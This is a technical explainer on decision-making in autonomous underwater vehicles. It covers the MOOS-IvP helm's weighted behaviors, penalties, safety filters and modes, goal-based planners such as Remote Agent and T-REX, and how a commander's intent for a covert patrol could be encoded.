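Write *x* for one possible action, such as a heading of 045 at 0.8 meters per second and a depth of 60 meters. If *k* behaviors are active, and behavior *i* has the objective function *fᵢ* and the weight *wᵢ*, the helm chooses the *x* that gives the largest value of

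*w*₁*f*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₖ*f*ₖ(*x*).

The decision space, the set of all possible actions, is finite because the helm chooses from fixed steps of heading, speed and depth. Benjamin sees no use in a command for 12.7863 knots if the vehicle can't hold its speed that precisely.

Even so, there can be many actions to compare. With 360 headings, 21 speeds and 101 depths, there are 763,560, and the helm may need an answer four times a second. It saves time by approximating each objective function with linear pieces. A piece covers a box in the decision space, such as headings from 030 to 050 at speeds from 0.6 to 0.8 meters per second. Within the box, the score is

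*m*₁*x*₁ + … + *m*ₙ*x*ₙ + *c*,

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the choices, such as heading and speed, and the other letters are constants for that piece.

To build the pieces, the software calculates the exact score at sample points and fits a linear function to each box. It can then divide the boxes where the fit is poor. Benjamin and colleagues illustrate this with a smooth hill defined over 251,001 points. One version covers it with 7,056 equal pieces. Another starts with 25 pieces and repeatedly splits the worst-fitting ones, ending with 225. Its pieces are small on the slopes and large on the flat ground around the hill.

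The solver searches for the best combination of one piece from each function. Three functions with 225 pieces each have about 11.4 million combinations, but in most of them no single action belongs to all three pieces. The solver uses a standard technique called branch and bound. It builds combinations one function at a time and drops a partial combination if its pieces do not overlap, or if even an optimistic estimate of its total is below the best total found so far. Starting from the previous cycle's decision makes the search about twice as fast, because the solver has a good total to compare against from the beginning.

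The solver drops only branches that cannot contain a better answer, so it always finds the highest total. That guarantee applies to the approximate functions, which may differ from the behaviors' exact scores. If the approximation of *fᵢ* is never wrong by more than *eᵢ*, the exact total for the chosen action can fall short of the true best by at most

2(*w*₁*e*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*e*ₖ).

In one of Benjamin's tests, a function with 1,000 pieces had an average error of 0.04 percent of its range and a worst error of 0.87 percent across 5,000 sampled points. If two functions scored from 0 to 100, each with a weight of 1, had errors no larger than that, the chosen action would score at most 3.5 points out of 200 below the best available one. For most missions, the approximation is probably a smaller source of error than the weights.

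The guarantee also covers only the current decision. The course that scores highest now may lead into a bay that the vehicle has to leave an hour later, unless a behavior's scores already account for that. Planners that reason over time can look further ahead.

### A weight is not a constraint

Suppose the vehicle can choose among three headings. Its next waypoint is due north, at 000, but a ship lies in that direction. The waypoint behavior and the avoidance behavior score the headings as follows.

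| Heading | Waypoint score | Avoidance score | Total with equal weights | Total with the waypoint weight tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| 045 | 70 | 60 | **130** | 270 |
| 090 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With equal weights, the helm chooses heading 045, a sensible compromise. With the waypoint weight tripled, it chooses 000, which has an avoidance score of zero, the lowest possible. The avoidance behavior is active and scores the headings correctly, and the solver finds the highest total. The vehicle still heads for the ship because a zero from one behavior adds no points to a heading's total but does not rule the heading out.

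Weights set how much a gain on one objective counts against a loss on another. If the avoidance weight is 1 and the waypoint weight is *w*, the helm chooses 000 over 045 when 100*w* is greater than 70*w* + 60, that is, when *w* is above 2. Raising *w* from 1 to 1.9 therefore changes nothing in this situation, but raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 turns the vehicle toward the ship. At exactly 2, the headings tie and the helm will usually keep its previous heading, though Benjamin and colleagues note that the solver's choice in a tie is not fully predictable.

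Some compromises cannot win at any weight. If heading 045 scored 45 on both objectives, its total would be 45*w* + 45, but the better of the other two headings would always total at least 50*w* + 50. A commander might still want the balanced option because each of the others fails completely on one objective, but someone would have to change the scores rather than the weights to produce it.

All three headings in the table are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other heading improves one score without lowering the other, so a heading can be optimal without being the right compromise. The choice among them depends only on the weights. Benjamin cites the decision theorist Kaisa Miettinen's warning that people find it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write down the mathematical function behind their own preferences. A decision maker in an office can look at the proposed answer and adjust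 the weights, but the helm on a submerged vehicle acts on each answer within a second and then calculates the next one.

### How the designers enforce limits

Interval programming has no separate list of forbidden actions, so Benjamin gives such an action a score of minus infinity, or in practice a large negative number. If the avoidance behavior scores heading 000 at −1,000 instead of 0, the total for 000 with the tripled waypoint weight falls from 300 to −700, and 045 again has the highest total.

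The penalty has to be larger than the most the other behaviors could gain combined. If planners raised the waypoint weight to 40, heading 000 would win by 3,000 points to 2,860 despite the penalty. They therefore need to recheck the penalties whenever they change a weight or add a behavior.

The solver also returns an answer when every action is forbidden. If all three headings carry the same penalty, the penalties cancel out, and the helm picks the heading with the highest total from the remaining scores. This can be useful in a narrow channel where the vehicle has to break some rule, because planners can give the more important rules larger penalties. If they want the vehicle to stop instead, they need a separate check, such as the operating-region behavior's all-stop.

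**A weight that grows as a ship approaches.** The collision-avoidance behavior has no influence beyond an outer distance *r*ₒ and its full weight *W* within an inner distance *r*ᵢ. At a range *r* between them, its weight is

*w*(*r*) = *W*(*r*ₒ − *r*) / (*r*ₒ − *r*ᵢ).

Suppose the waypoint weight is 100, the full avoidance weight is 300, and the two distances are 3,000 and 1,000 meters. If the scores in the table stayed the same as the ship approached, the vehicle would hold its course until the range was about 2,670 meters, turn to 045, and then turn to 090 at about 1,830 meters. These distances would mean more to a commander than the weights, so planners could calculate them for a few typical encounters and ask the commander to approve them instead of the weights.

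The scores themselves depend on how close each course would bring the vehicle to the ship. The behavior assumes that the ship keeps its course and speed, and calculates the distance *d* after *t* seconds from

*d*² = *k*₂*t*² + *k*₁*t* + *k*₀,

where the constants come from the two positions and velocities. The distance is smallest at *t* = −*k*₁ / 2*k*₂. If that moment lies beyond the period the behavior examines, the behavior uses the distance at the end of the period.

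In the 2010 version, the period is 60 seconds unless planners change it, which could be far too short for a slow vehicle. In the earlier case, a ship approaches head-on from 5,000 meters away at 10 meters per second. After a minute, it is still about 4,400 meters away, whatever the vehicle does. If any distance over 1,000 meters earns the top score, all headings score the same until the ship is about 1,600 meters away. In the 160 seconds left, the vehicle can move only about 140 meters aside, instead of the 450 it could have moved by reacting at once. Extending the period to ten minutes would fix this, but no change in the weights would.

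Some AUVs tow a line of hydrophones, which a sharp turn can damage. A MOOS-IvP behavior protects the line by averaging the vehicle's recent headings and sharply lowering the score of any heading too far from that average. Benjamin and colleagues describe the result as effectively a constraint. In their simulation, the behavior allowed headings within 45 degrees of a 20-second average, a turn rate of about 2.25 degrees per second. At 0.9 meters per second, that gives a turning radius of about 23 meters. When a waypoint required a near reversal, the simulated vehicle made a wide turn instead of a hairpin.

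Adding scores works badly when the commander wants the vehicle to pursue only one of several alternatives. Suppose the vehicle detects two contacts, one to the northwest and one to the northeast, and has a separate behavior for investigating each. Each behavior scores its own contact's direction at 100, due north at 60 and the other contact's direction at 0. Due north wins with a total of 120, against 100 for either contact's direction, so the vehicle heads between the contacts. Benjamin recommends merging such behaviors into one, which can choose a contact and then score headings for that contact only.

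**A filter after the helm.** A newer remedy acts on the command that comes out of the solver. MIT's *MOOS-IvP-Multi*, a package presented in 2026, surrounds the helm and the vehicle's controller with a filter that changes a dangerous command as little as possible. It uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the vehicle is from an unsafe state. If *h* is the distance to a ship minus the minimum safe distance, the usual rule is

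*dh*/*dt* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive constant. The gap may close quickly while it is large, but has to close more slowly as it shrinks. The filter chooses the command closest to the helm's that obeys the rule.

A high waypoint weight cannot override such a filter, so a true limit is much better enforced there than in the weighted sum. MIT has tested the filter experimentally and lets users set the positions a vessel can reach from trials with that vessel. The filter still depends on detecting the ship, and it cannot find a safe command if none exists because the vehicle is too slow.

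### Modes and run conditions

A run condition decides whether a behavior takes part at all. *Intro to the IvP Helm and Behaviors* (Benjamin, 2026) uses a practice mission called "Alpha", in which a vehicle follows a survey route and then goes home. Each part has its own waypoint behavior with a weight of 100. The two behaviors never compete, because the survey behavior runs only while the variable RETURN is false and the return behavior runs only while it is true. When the survey behavior finishes, it posts "RETURN = true", and the vehicle heads home.

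The conditions and messages therefore determine the order of the tasks, and a reviewer who read only the weights would miss it. The reviewer would also need to know what counts as finishing. In the Alpha mission, the survey behavior counts a waypoint as reached if the vehicle comes within 5 meters of it, or comes within 15 meters and then starts to move away. In another lecture, Benjamin (2026) describes an additional test that counts the waypoint as reached when the vehicle crosses a line through it at right angles to the planned track. This keeps the vehicle from circling back for a point it narrowly missed, but on a long transit with a strong crosscurrent, it might also count a waypoint as reached when the vehicle passes far to one side.

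Long missions can have dozens of such conditions. Mode declarations group them into named phases with subphases, so planners can attach a behavior to a phase instead of writing out its conditions each time. A behavior attached to "Active" runs in every mode below it, such as "Active:Returning". Collision avoidance fits well there because a commander usually wants it in every phase. The strait-watching mission might have these modes.

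| Mode | When it applies | Behaviors that run |
|---|---|---|
| Active:Returning | The patrol is over or energy is low | Follow the route home, avoid collisions |
| Active:Reporting | The vehicle is on patrol, a report is waiting, and no known ship is within 3 kilometers | Surface and transmit, avoid collisions |
| Active:Patrolling | Neither of the others applies | Circle in the patrol area, hold depth, avoid collisions |

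Under these rules, the vehicle stays submerged if it hears a submarine leaving while the trawler is two kilometers away. The surfacing behavior does not run, so its weight has no effect. This makes the commander's preference for secrecy an absolute rule. If the commander would accept some risk to send an urgent warning, the planners could instead let the surfacing behavior run and give it a weight that rises with the urgency of the report.

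The helm recomputes the mode in every cycle, so if a ship's estimated range moved back and forth across the 3-kilometer line, say between 2.9 and 3.1 kilometers, the vehicle might repeatedly start to surface and dive again. Planners can prevent this by setting two distances, such as 3.5 kilometers to begin a report and 3 to break it off.

Small settings can also change how the vehicle carries out an order. A planner can give a behavior a maximum duration, and the clock starts when the behavior first runs. By default, the clock keeps running while the behavior is idle, so a patrol behavior with a 21-day limit that was idle for four of those days would patrol for 17. Another setting pauses the clock during idle time. "Watch the channel for three weeks" could mean three weeks in total or three weeks of actual patrol, so somebody has to ask the commander.

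Conditions can trade one part of the intent for another without using weights. The station-keeping behavior has a low-power option that lets the vehicle drift and starts the motor only when it has drifted too far. Planners can make the depth behavior run only while the vehicle is driving back, so a buoyant vehicle drifts at the surface and dives for the return trip. This saves energy on a scientific mission, but on the strait patrol it would leave the vehicle floating in view of passing ships.

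### Sea trials in 2008 and 2009

The need for mode declarations became clear during GLINT'08, a large trial that MIT, a NATO research center and several partners ran near the Italian island of Pianosa in the summer of 2008. Five or six underwater vehicles from different builders worked together, most of them running MOOS-IvP. Operators on a ship sent them commands by acoustic modem.

In one test, the AUV Unicorn followed another vehicle at a fixed distance and bearing. It had no continuous contact with the leader, so it estimated the leader's position from the last status report. If the reports became too old, Unicorn circled until they resumed. Unicorn also avoided a buoy and the leader without help from its operators. The following year, in Florida, two AUVs circled a metal cylinder at 80 meters while keeping a 60-degree angle between them. Each adjusted its speed based on the other's estimated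 position.

These trials are good evidence that the helm can combine several objectives on real vehicles, but they also exposed a weakness in how people set up the missions. Benjamin and colleagues report unintended conflicts and mishaps among the behaviors in GLINT'08, and they added mode declarations to the helm afterward. They credit this change with helping to eliminate mishaps in five or six later field campaigns. But they also introduced stricter control over configuration files, where simple human error had caused many earlier mishaps, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the modes.

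Circling was acceptable for Unicorn because the leader or an operator would probably contact it again. Benjamin and colleagues designed their network for operators who receive information 10 to 30 minutes late and can adjust the mission every few hours or once a day. That is less contact than a remotely controlled vehicle has, but far more than the strait-watching vehicle would have on a secret patrol.

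### A second planner on the Charles River

A weighted sum works well for choosing the next heading but poorly for finding a route through a crowded area. In July 2021, engineers from MIT and the Scottish company SeeByte tried to make one system do both well. *Coordinating Multiple Autonomies to Improve Mission Performance*, by Cesar, DeFilippo and colleagues, describes how they joined MOOS-IvP to SeeByte's Neptune planner and tested the combination on RoboWhaler, an autonomous motorboat, in the Charles River between Boston and Cambridge.

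Neptune found a short route across the river that avoided known obstacles and excluded areas, and sent it to the helm as a list of waypoints. The helm steered along the route and sent back the positions of obstacles that the boat's sensors detected. If one of them blocked the way, Neptune sent a new route.

Small movements of an obstacle could have produced a stream of slightly different routes and made the boat weave. Neptune therefore replaced a usable route only if the Fréchet distance between it and the new one exceeded a set threshold. If two boats follow the two routes from start to finish, free to vary their speeds but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance is the smallest possible value of the widest gap between them. With a threshold of 50 meters, for example, Neptune would not switch to a better route whose Fréchet distance from the current one was 30 meters. A high threshold gives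 a steadier course but keeps the boat on outdated routes for longer.

The helm's obstacle-avoidance behavior took over if Neptune never received a report of an obstacle, classified the change as too small to require replanning, or could not respond in time to a fast-moving boat.

In the tests, the engineers placed buoys in RoboWhaler's path, and one of them drove a skiff toward it. The boat also had to pass kayakers who happened to be on the river. Cesar and colleagues report that Neptune planned safe paths around the buoys and a pair of kayaks. They do not report how many crossings the boat made, how close it came to anything, or how often the helm had to step in. The trial shows that the two systems can work together, but not how reliably. RoboWhaler's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) also let it detect a kayak far more easily than a submerged vehicle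 can.

Two design choices would matter more on an unattended mission. First, Neptune could override the helm's default settings for behaviors and constraints, at launch and during the mission. A commander who approved those settings would also have to approve Neptune's rules for changing them. Second, the engineers tested a "pass-through" mode in which Neptune sent headings and speeds directly to the boat. This mode switches off all the helm's decision-making behaviors, including the obstacle avoidance that corrects Neptune's mistakes. Neptune steered safely around an obstacle in the test, but a mission that allowed this mode would need another safeguard against collisions.

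### The software in 2026

MOOS-IvP is now mature by the standards of research software. MIT estimates that more than 35 person-years of work have gone into it and says that people have used it on dozens of types of vehicle since its first release in 2006. The US Office of Naval Research has been the main funder, and companies such as Lockheed Martin and Thales have supported related projects. Students can use it too. Nordbye, in *Coastal Monitoring 2025 & 2026*, describes an autonomous survey vessel that 20 students from five universities built in Norway using MOOS-IvP.

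The rules for behaviors are still changing. In November 2024, MIT added a "disabled" state and, later that month, the ability to disable and re-enable individual contacts. Disabling a contact could help if a false one kept pushing the vehicle off its route, but it could also remove a real ship from the helm's calculations. Planners would have to decide what evidence justifies using it on a vehicle with no operator.

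A setting's meaning can change between versions of the helm. In 2010, a behavior posted its "run flag", a message that sets a variable, in every cycle while it was running. In Benjamin's 2026 lecture, the behavior posts this flag only when it starts to run, and a separate flag covers every cycle. If another program changed the variable while the behavior was running, the old run flag could change it back, but the new one would not. A team that reuses an approved mission file with a newer helm should therefore test it again, even if the file is unchanged.

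Other programs can also change any behavior's settings, including its weight, during a mission. Operators near the vehicle can use this to correct a poor choice, but on a long mission the changes would have to come from software on board. In the 2010 version, a faulty setting at launch stops the helm from starting. If the same fault appears in an update during the mission, the helm only issues a warning and keeps the old value. This is a sensible way to keep the vehicle running, but nobody would read the warning until the vehicle returned.

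Recent work has made it easier to connect the helm to other systems. In *MOOS External Interface & TAK Autonomy Integration*, presented at a July 2026 workshop, DeFilippo and Randeni (2026) described links to ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework, and to TAK, a family of map applications that military teams use to share positions. An operator can use TAK to send routes and waypoints to a vehicle running MOOS-IvP while the vehicle is in communication.

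## Onboard planners that work from goals

An onboard planner can work out that a vehicle has to leave its patrol area on day 31 to be home by day 40. The MOOS-IvP helm, which picks a heading, speed and depth for the next moment, does not do this. The planner receives goals, such as "listen in this channel for 21 days", and a model that describes the actions the vehicle can take, what each requires and what each changes. It searches for a set of actions that achieves the goals without breaking the model's rules. If something goes wrong at sea, it can search for another way to reach the same goals.

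Engineers first tried goal-based onboard planners in spacecraft, which can also lose contact with their operators. In 1993, NASA lost contact with Mars Observer a few days before it was due to enter orbit. Brian Williams, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, recalls in MIT News' *MIT engineers hand “cognitive” control to underwater robots* that experts on Earth were ready to diagnose and repair the fault but could not reach the spacecraft. NASA concluded that some of that expertise had to be on board.

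### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe on its way to an asteroid. Spacecraft normally follow long sequences of timed commands that people write on the ground. According to Bernard, Gamble and colleagues in *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report*, Remote Agent instead received two goals, which were to spend an hour each day working out the spacecraft's orbit and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

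Its planner worked out the rest. Calculating the orbit required photographs of asteroids, so the planner queried the navigation software for which asteroids to use and added turns to point the camera at each one. Running the engine required 2,416 watts and a fixed heading, with the engine in standby immediately before and after. No programmer had written those steps in that order. If there was too little time for every goal, the planner could reject low-priority ones.

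A second program, the executive, broke each planned task into commands and checked that the spacecraft stayed in the required state. If a device had to be on for an hour and went off after 20 minutes, the executive would switch it back on. The software had to check the rest of the plan before making a repair, because some repairs could cause new problems. For example, the motors that aimed the engine shared an electronics board with the motors that aimed the solar panels, so resetting the board to fix the engine would temporarily leave the panels without control.

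The third program, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. It had a simple model of how each component behaves when working and when failed, and it looked for the most likely combination of working and failed components that fitted the sensor readings. Suppose the executive turns on a camera, the switch's sensor still reads "off", and another sensor detects current flowing to the camera. A broken switch sensor would explain both readings, while a broken switch would not explain the current. An underwater vehicle could use the same reasoning before aborting to tell a leak from a faulty leak detector, if it had other sensors that a real leak would affect.

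Remote Agent handled minor faults without changing the plan. After a serious fault, it dropped the plan, put the spacecraft in a standby mode and made a new plan for the remaining goals. Planning took 50 to 90 minutes on the spacecraft's 20-megahertz processor. A coasting spacecraft can usually wait that long, but an underwater vehicle that stopped its motor for 90 minutes in a current of 0.2 meters per second would drift about 1.1 kilometers.

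*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, describes the flight, which began on Monday, May 17. The engineers simulated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position. Remote Agent failed to turn the camera off and made a new plan that left it on. Later, two parts of the executive were each waiting for the other, so the engine did not stop on schedule. The team noticed this about 20 hours into the run and ended it with about 70 percent of the objectives met.

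On Friday, the team ran a new six-hour scenario, designed and tested in about ten hours, and completed the remaining objectives. Remote Agent correctly traced a fault to a sensor rather than the device it was measuring, and switched to other thrusters when one appeared to be stuck off, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*.

The experiment is good evidence that software can turn a few goals into working commands on a real spacecraft. It is weaker evidence that such software can operate alone for long periods. Remote Agent was in control for little more than a day in total, and engineers chose the hardware faults in advance and monitored the spacecraft around the clock. People on the ground had to deal with an unplanned fault in the executive.

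### Timelines and tokens in T-REX

Kanna Rajan, one of Remote Agent's developers, later joined the research institute MBARI and worked on T-REX (Teleo-Reactive Executive), a planner for AUVs that borrows Remote Agent's way of representing time.

A timeline records the past and planned future of one thing that can change, such as the vehicle's position or its current command. It consists of tokens, which are statements that hold between a start and an end time, such as "descending to 100 meters" or "at the south waypoint". Rules in the model connect the tokens. For example, before the vehicle can be at a waypoint, it must travel there. It must also be at the surface during a satellite fix, which the model defines as a depth of 0.3 meters or less. If a goal adds a token for a satellite fix, the planner must therefore add an ascent.

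The start and end of a token can each be a range of times. In one of the institute's examples, a descent starts at tick 10 and lasts 50 to 55 ticks. A tick is T-REX's unit of time, which the engineers set to one second for their sea trials. The next token, a run toward a waypoint, can start from tick 60 to tick 65. If another rule requires the vehicle to head for the surface at tick 110, the run will last 45 to 50 ticks.

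If the vehicle reaches its depth at tick 62, the 48-tick run starts then, and the planner does not need a new plan. A timed script would need a single figure for the descent. The planner's ranges still have to be realistic. If the descent takes 58 ticks, it falls outside the planned range, and the planner has to repair or replace the plan.

### Reactors with different horizons

A plan for a ten-hour mission may take minutes to work out, but an instrument may need a decision within a second. T-REX handles this by dividing the work among several control loops, called reactors. Each has its own timelines, look-ahead and time limit for planning.

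| Reactor | What it handles | How far ahead it plans | Time allowed for planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission Manager | The goals of the mission | The whole mission | Minutes, if necessary |
| Navigator | Routes, dives and surfacing | About a minute | One second |
| Science Operator | Instruments and survey patterns | About a minute | One second |
| Executive | Commands to the vehicle's existing control software | Not at all | None |

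Exactly one reactor owns each timeline and decides what goes on it. Other reactors can read the timeline and request goals on it. For example, if the Science Operator detects a boundary between two water masses, it can request a change from an up-and-down path to a horizontal zigzag. The Navigator then has to fit that request in with the vehicle's other movements.

At the start of each tick, the reactors synchronize. Each reactor publishes the current values of the timelines it owns, and all the reactors must agree on the present state, with observations overriding expectations. Suppose the Navigator's plan has the vehicle at the surface for a satellite fix, but the Executive reports a depth of one meter. The Navigator drops the expected value and, if the plan can no longer work, the plan too. It can change its future plans but not the values already recorded for the past.

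The reactors then pass on any goals that are due and use the rest of the tick for planning. They plan in small steps, so a reactor that needs several ticks to finish a plan still takes in new observations while planning.

If an owner publishes no new value, the other reactors treat the old one as current. This saves computing time because many values rarely change, but it also makes a sensor that has stopped reporting look like one with a steady reading. MOOS-IvP addresses this problem with age limits on data. Remote Agent had a similar weakness. During its Friday run, a message about the engine's state was lost, and the program's record of the engine no longer matched its real state. The error did no harm, but Bernard and colleagues note that repeating the values periodically would have prevented it.

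### When one reactor passes a goal to another

A reactor that receives a goal too late may not have time to plan for it. If it receives the goal too early, it may commit to something that the sender later has to withdraw. T-REX uses three quantities to set the timing:

- τ is the current tick.
- λ is the receiving reactor's latency, the most ticks it may need to plan for a request.
- π is its look-ahead, the number of ticks over which it plans.

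If the reactor receives a goal now, it might not have a plan ready until τ + λ. The goal should therefore be able to start at that tick or later. From there, the reactor looks π ticks ahead, so it has no use yet for a goal that starts after τ + λ + π. Together, these limits give the dispatch window:

*H* = [τ + λ, τ + λ + π].

The sender passes the goal on as soon as any of its possible start times falls within this window. For a goal that can start anywhere from tick *a* to tick *b*, this means

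*a* ≤ τ + λ + π and *b* ≥ τ + λ.

Suppose the Mission Manager has a goal for the vehicle to start heading south between ticks 600 and 630, and the Navigator has a latency of 1 tick and a look-ahead of 60 ticks. The first condition gives τ ≥ 539. At tick 539, the window runs from 540 to 600 and just reaches the goal's earliest start, so the Mission Manager sends the goal. If something delays the message, the second condition sets the deadline at tick 629. After that, the Navigator might not finish planning before the latest permitted start.

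The Executive does not plan, so λ and π are both zero and its window is the current tick. In the earlier example, the Navigator sends it the descent at tick 10 and the run to the waypoint only when the descent ends, between ticks 60 and 65.

A long look-ahead lets the planner save energy now for a task tomorrow, but it also means more possibilities to search and more plans to revise when conditions change. A three-week patrol lasts about 1.8 million one-second ticks, so the reactor that manages the patrol would probably work from a coarse plan in hours or days and leave second-by-second decisions to the reactors below it.

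### A transit with constant interruptions

MBARI's engineers tested T-REX on an AUV in Monterey Bay, with a support ship nearby. They described the northern part of the bay as a small network of waypoints and gave the vehicle the goal of reaching the southern waypoint. They also added a rule that it must surface every 100 seconds and stay there for at least 40 seconds. It therefore spent more than a quarter of the mission at the surface, and no single dive was long enough to complete the transit.

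The Navigator broke the goal into a descent and a run toward the waypoint, then cut the run short when the vehicle was due to surface for a satellite fix. After the fix, the software compared the distance covered with the distance required and generated another goal for the remainder. This repeated until the vehicle reached the waypoint. Once, the satellite fix arrived well before the 40 seconds were up, and the planner added an idle period to fill the rest.

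In a longer mission, the vehicle had to visit the western waypoint and then go north. It reached the waypoint with some time left before its next surfacing. The planner calculated that the vehicle could use this time and sent it north immediately.

MBARI's engineers described this as something a script written in advance could not do. That is true of a plain list of timed steps, but a MOOS-IvP mission could also interrupt a transit to surface, using a periodic surfacing behavior, and resume afterward. T-REX's advantage is that it keeps the surfacing rule, the route and the available time in one plan, so it can check whether the next activity fits before starting it. The trial was short and went normally, so it provides little evidence about serious failures.

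### Samples from a layer nobody could see

In its next trials, the institute gave T-REX the harder goal of taking water samples inside features whose positions nobody knew beforehand. McGann, Py and colleagues describe two of these surveys in *Adaptive Control for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, one looking for a sheet of suspended particles above an underwater canyon and the other for a plume of water flowing out of a coastal inlet.

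The planner needed a way to judge whether the vehicle was inside the feature, so the researchers added a hidden Markov model, a standard method for estimating a state that sensors cannot observe directly. Here the state *s* is either "in" or "out". After each sensor reading *c*, the software calculates

*p*ₜ(*s*) = *a* × *p*(*c* | *s*) × Σ *p*(*s* | *s*′) × *p*ₜ₋₁(*s*′),

where *s*′ is the previous state, the sum covers both possible previous states, and *a* scales the two results so that they add up to 1.

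Suppose the vehicle has a 20 percent chance of being inside the layer and, under the model, a 90 percent chance of staying in the same state until the next reading. Just before that reading, the chance of being inside is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26 percent. If the reading is four times as likely inside the layer as outside, the chance rises to about 58 percent. A second such reading raises it to 84 percent.

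A rule in the model requires a new sample when "in" becomes much more likely than "out" and the vehicle is far enough from its last sample. The planner then chooses an empty container and schedules the command to fill it. The software also used the estimates from each survey line to set the distance to the next one.

T-REX found and sampled both features and took no samples outside them. During the canyon survey, it issued 188 commands in four hours that an operator would otherwise have had to write beforehand. Many were routine steps, so the count overstates how much planning the software did. T-REX had no planning to do 90 percent of the time, because its flexible plan allowed for most of what happened. When it did have to replan, only the Navigator's short-term plan changed.

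*Towards deliberative control in marine robotics* (Rajan, Py and Barreiro, 2012) reports that MBARI was using T-REX regularly by 2012. Related planning methods also came into use on ships and at shore stations. *Advancing multi vehicle deployments in oceanographic field experiments* describes EUROPtus, a planner that assigned tasks to vehicles during an experiment off the Azores, where drones searched for whales and dolphins and reported their positions. Its designers deliberately left many constraints out of the model. That is reasonable when people are there to account for the missing constraints, but a submerged vehicle on its own can apply only the constraints in its model.

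### The glider at Scott Reef

In March and April 2015, Williams, by then a professor at MIT, helped test another goal-based planner on an underwater glider at Scott Reef, off Western Australia. MIT News compares its parts to a ship's crew. A "captain" chose which places to visit and when, a "navigator" found the routes, and an "engineer" diagnosed faults. Operators could give the system a list of places, time limits and a minimum height above the seafloor. Several other robots were working on the reef at the same time. If one took longer than expected in an area, the glider could rearrange its remaining tasks and stay where it was to avoid a collision.

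Williams said the team wanted to show that vehicles could plan and replan their missions "alone, without human support", but the trial still relied on people. KISS's *2017 Technical Development Progress Update* (2017), a project report to the Keck Institute for Space Studies at Caltech, describes the planner as a decision support system for the glider's operators. They used it to plan observations between surfacings, and it wrote scripts that the glider could run. In Marine Technology News' *A New Age for Underwater Autonomy*, Williams recalls that the team added capabilities in layers and adapted them each day. The trial is good evidence that software can turn goals into safe routes through a reef, where the team believed nobody had used a glider before. It does not show how well the planner would perform on a vehicle without operators.

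The project's planner could also account for risk through chance constraints, which limit the probability that a plan will fail in a stated way. For example, a commander could accept a 5 percent chance of the vehicle hitting the seabed during the mission. If the vehicle had to pass through three narrow channels with estimated risks of 1, 1 and 4 percent, the total risk could be as high as 6 percent, so the planner would have to find another route or drop a task. A commander may find this limit easier to set than a behavior's weight, but it is reliable only if the risk estimates are accurate.

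In September 2016, a glider using the system surveyed natural oil and gas seeps off Santa Barbara, California. It reached 13 of 18 target locations within their time limits, in currents of up to 80 percent of its own speed. At that strength, a leg directly against the current takes nine times as long as the same leg with it, so the order of visits matters a great deal. On goal-based missions, it is normal for a vehicle to do useful work and still miss some goals, in this case more than a quarter of them, so somebody has to decide beforehand which ones it can miss.

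### Planners since 2025

Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution has tested DINOS-R, a planner somewhat like T-REX, on its deep-sea vehicle Sentry as a replacement for older mission software. *Deployment and Development of a Cognitive Teleoreactive Framework for Deep Sea Autonomy* (Thierauf, 2025) describes DINOS-R as combining machine learning and fast reactive behaviors with symbolic planning, which uses explicit facts and rules. Thierauf includes symbolic planning to make the vehicle's behavior understandable and repeatable, which would also help a commander who has to approve it.

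Other researchers have widened the planning model to cover the vehicle's hardware and software configurations as well as its tasks. *Plan your Self-Adaptation! Ontology-Mediated Task and Architecture Co-adaptation Planning for Robots* (2026) uses the example of an AUV that must find and follow a pipeline. If a thruster fails, the vehicle changes its configuration to recover the thruster. If the water becomes murky during the search, it flies closer to the seabed. Neither change affects the list of tasks, but a critically low battery does, because the vehicle must interrupt its work to recharge, which needs its own configuration.

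The longest recent trials used a planner called GALE to guide gliders under human supervision. *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (2026) reports more than three months and 1,000 kilometers of autonomous operation across two campaigns. At first, GALE piloted the gliders only during working hours, and people took over at other times. By the start of the second campaign, the pilots were comfortable with only checking on it regularly. This is much better evidence of endurance than T-REX's four-hour survey. But GALE works through the glider pilots' software, so it depends on contact that a vehicle on a secret patrol would avoid.

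*A Beacon Based Solution for Autonomous UUVs GNSS-Denied Stealthy Navigation* (2026) proposes that vehicles on secret missions navigate from one underwater beacon to the next. The planner breaks the mission into smaller tasks. If a vehicle does not detect a beacon when expected, it replans with any other vehicles in communication range. A missed detection can therefore override the planned position, but someone has to install the beacons first.

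Researchers have also begun using language models to propose plans. In an experiment described in *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026), a vehicle with a fault in its lower rudder could no longer make turns with a 4-meter radius. A language model suggested a 12-meter radius and half the original speed. Before the vehicle used the new plan, a separate program checked that it kept a safe distance from the lake's edge, stayed within the speed limits and required no turn tighter than the damaged vehicle's minimum of about 10 meters. The plan passed on the first attempt and the vehicle completed its mission. This setup lets the language model propose unusual plans, but their safety depends on how well the checking program models the damaged vehicle.

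### Where the commander's intent sits

With a planner, a commander's wishes are spread among goals, priorities and rules. The strait-watching mission might look like this.

| What the commander wants | How engineers could enter it | What the planner does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the deep channel for three weeks | 21 goals, each for a day of listening | Schedules as many as time and energy allow |
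| Report departures promptly | A new goal for each detected submarine, with a deadline | Fits a surfacing into the plan |
| Stay undetected | A rule that the vehicle may surface only when no known ship is within 3 kilometers | Rejects any plan that breaks the rule |
| Come home with the recordings | A high-priority goal with a latest arrival date | Works backward to the latest departure |

Unlike a branching script, the planner does not need anyone to write the branches between the 21 goals, and it can work with exact quantities. Suppose a day of listening uses 1 percent of the battery, the trip home uses 25 percent, and the commander wants a reserve of 15 percent. A vehicle that reaches the strait with 61 percent can listen for all 21 days, but if a strong current leaves it with 52 percent, it can listen for only 12.

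The commander has to say which 12 days. If every day has the same priority, the planner may choose the first 12 because it processed them first. If the fleet will pass through the area in the third week, those days need a higher priority. The engineers also have to define what a priority means. One important goal might outrank any number of lesser ones, or ten lesser ones together might outweigh it. These two definitions can produce very different patrols.

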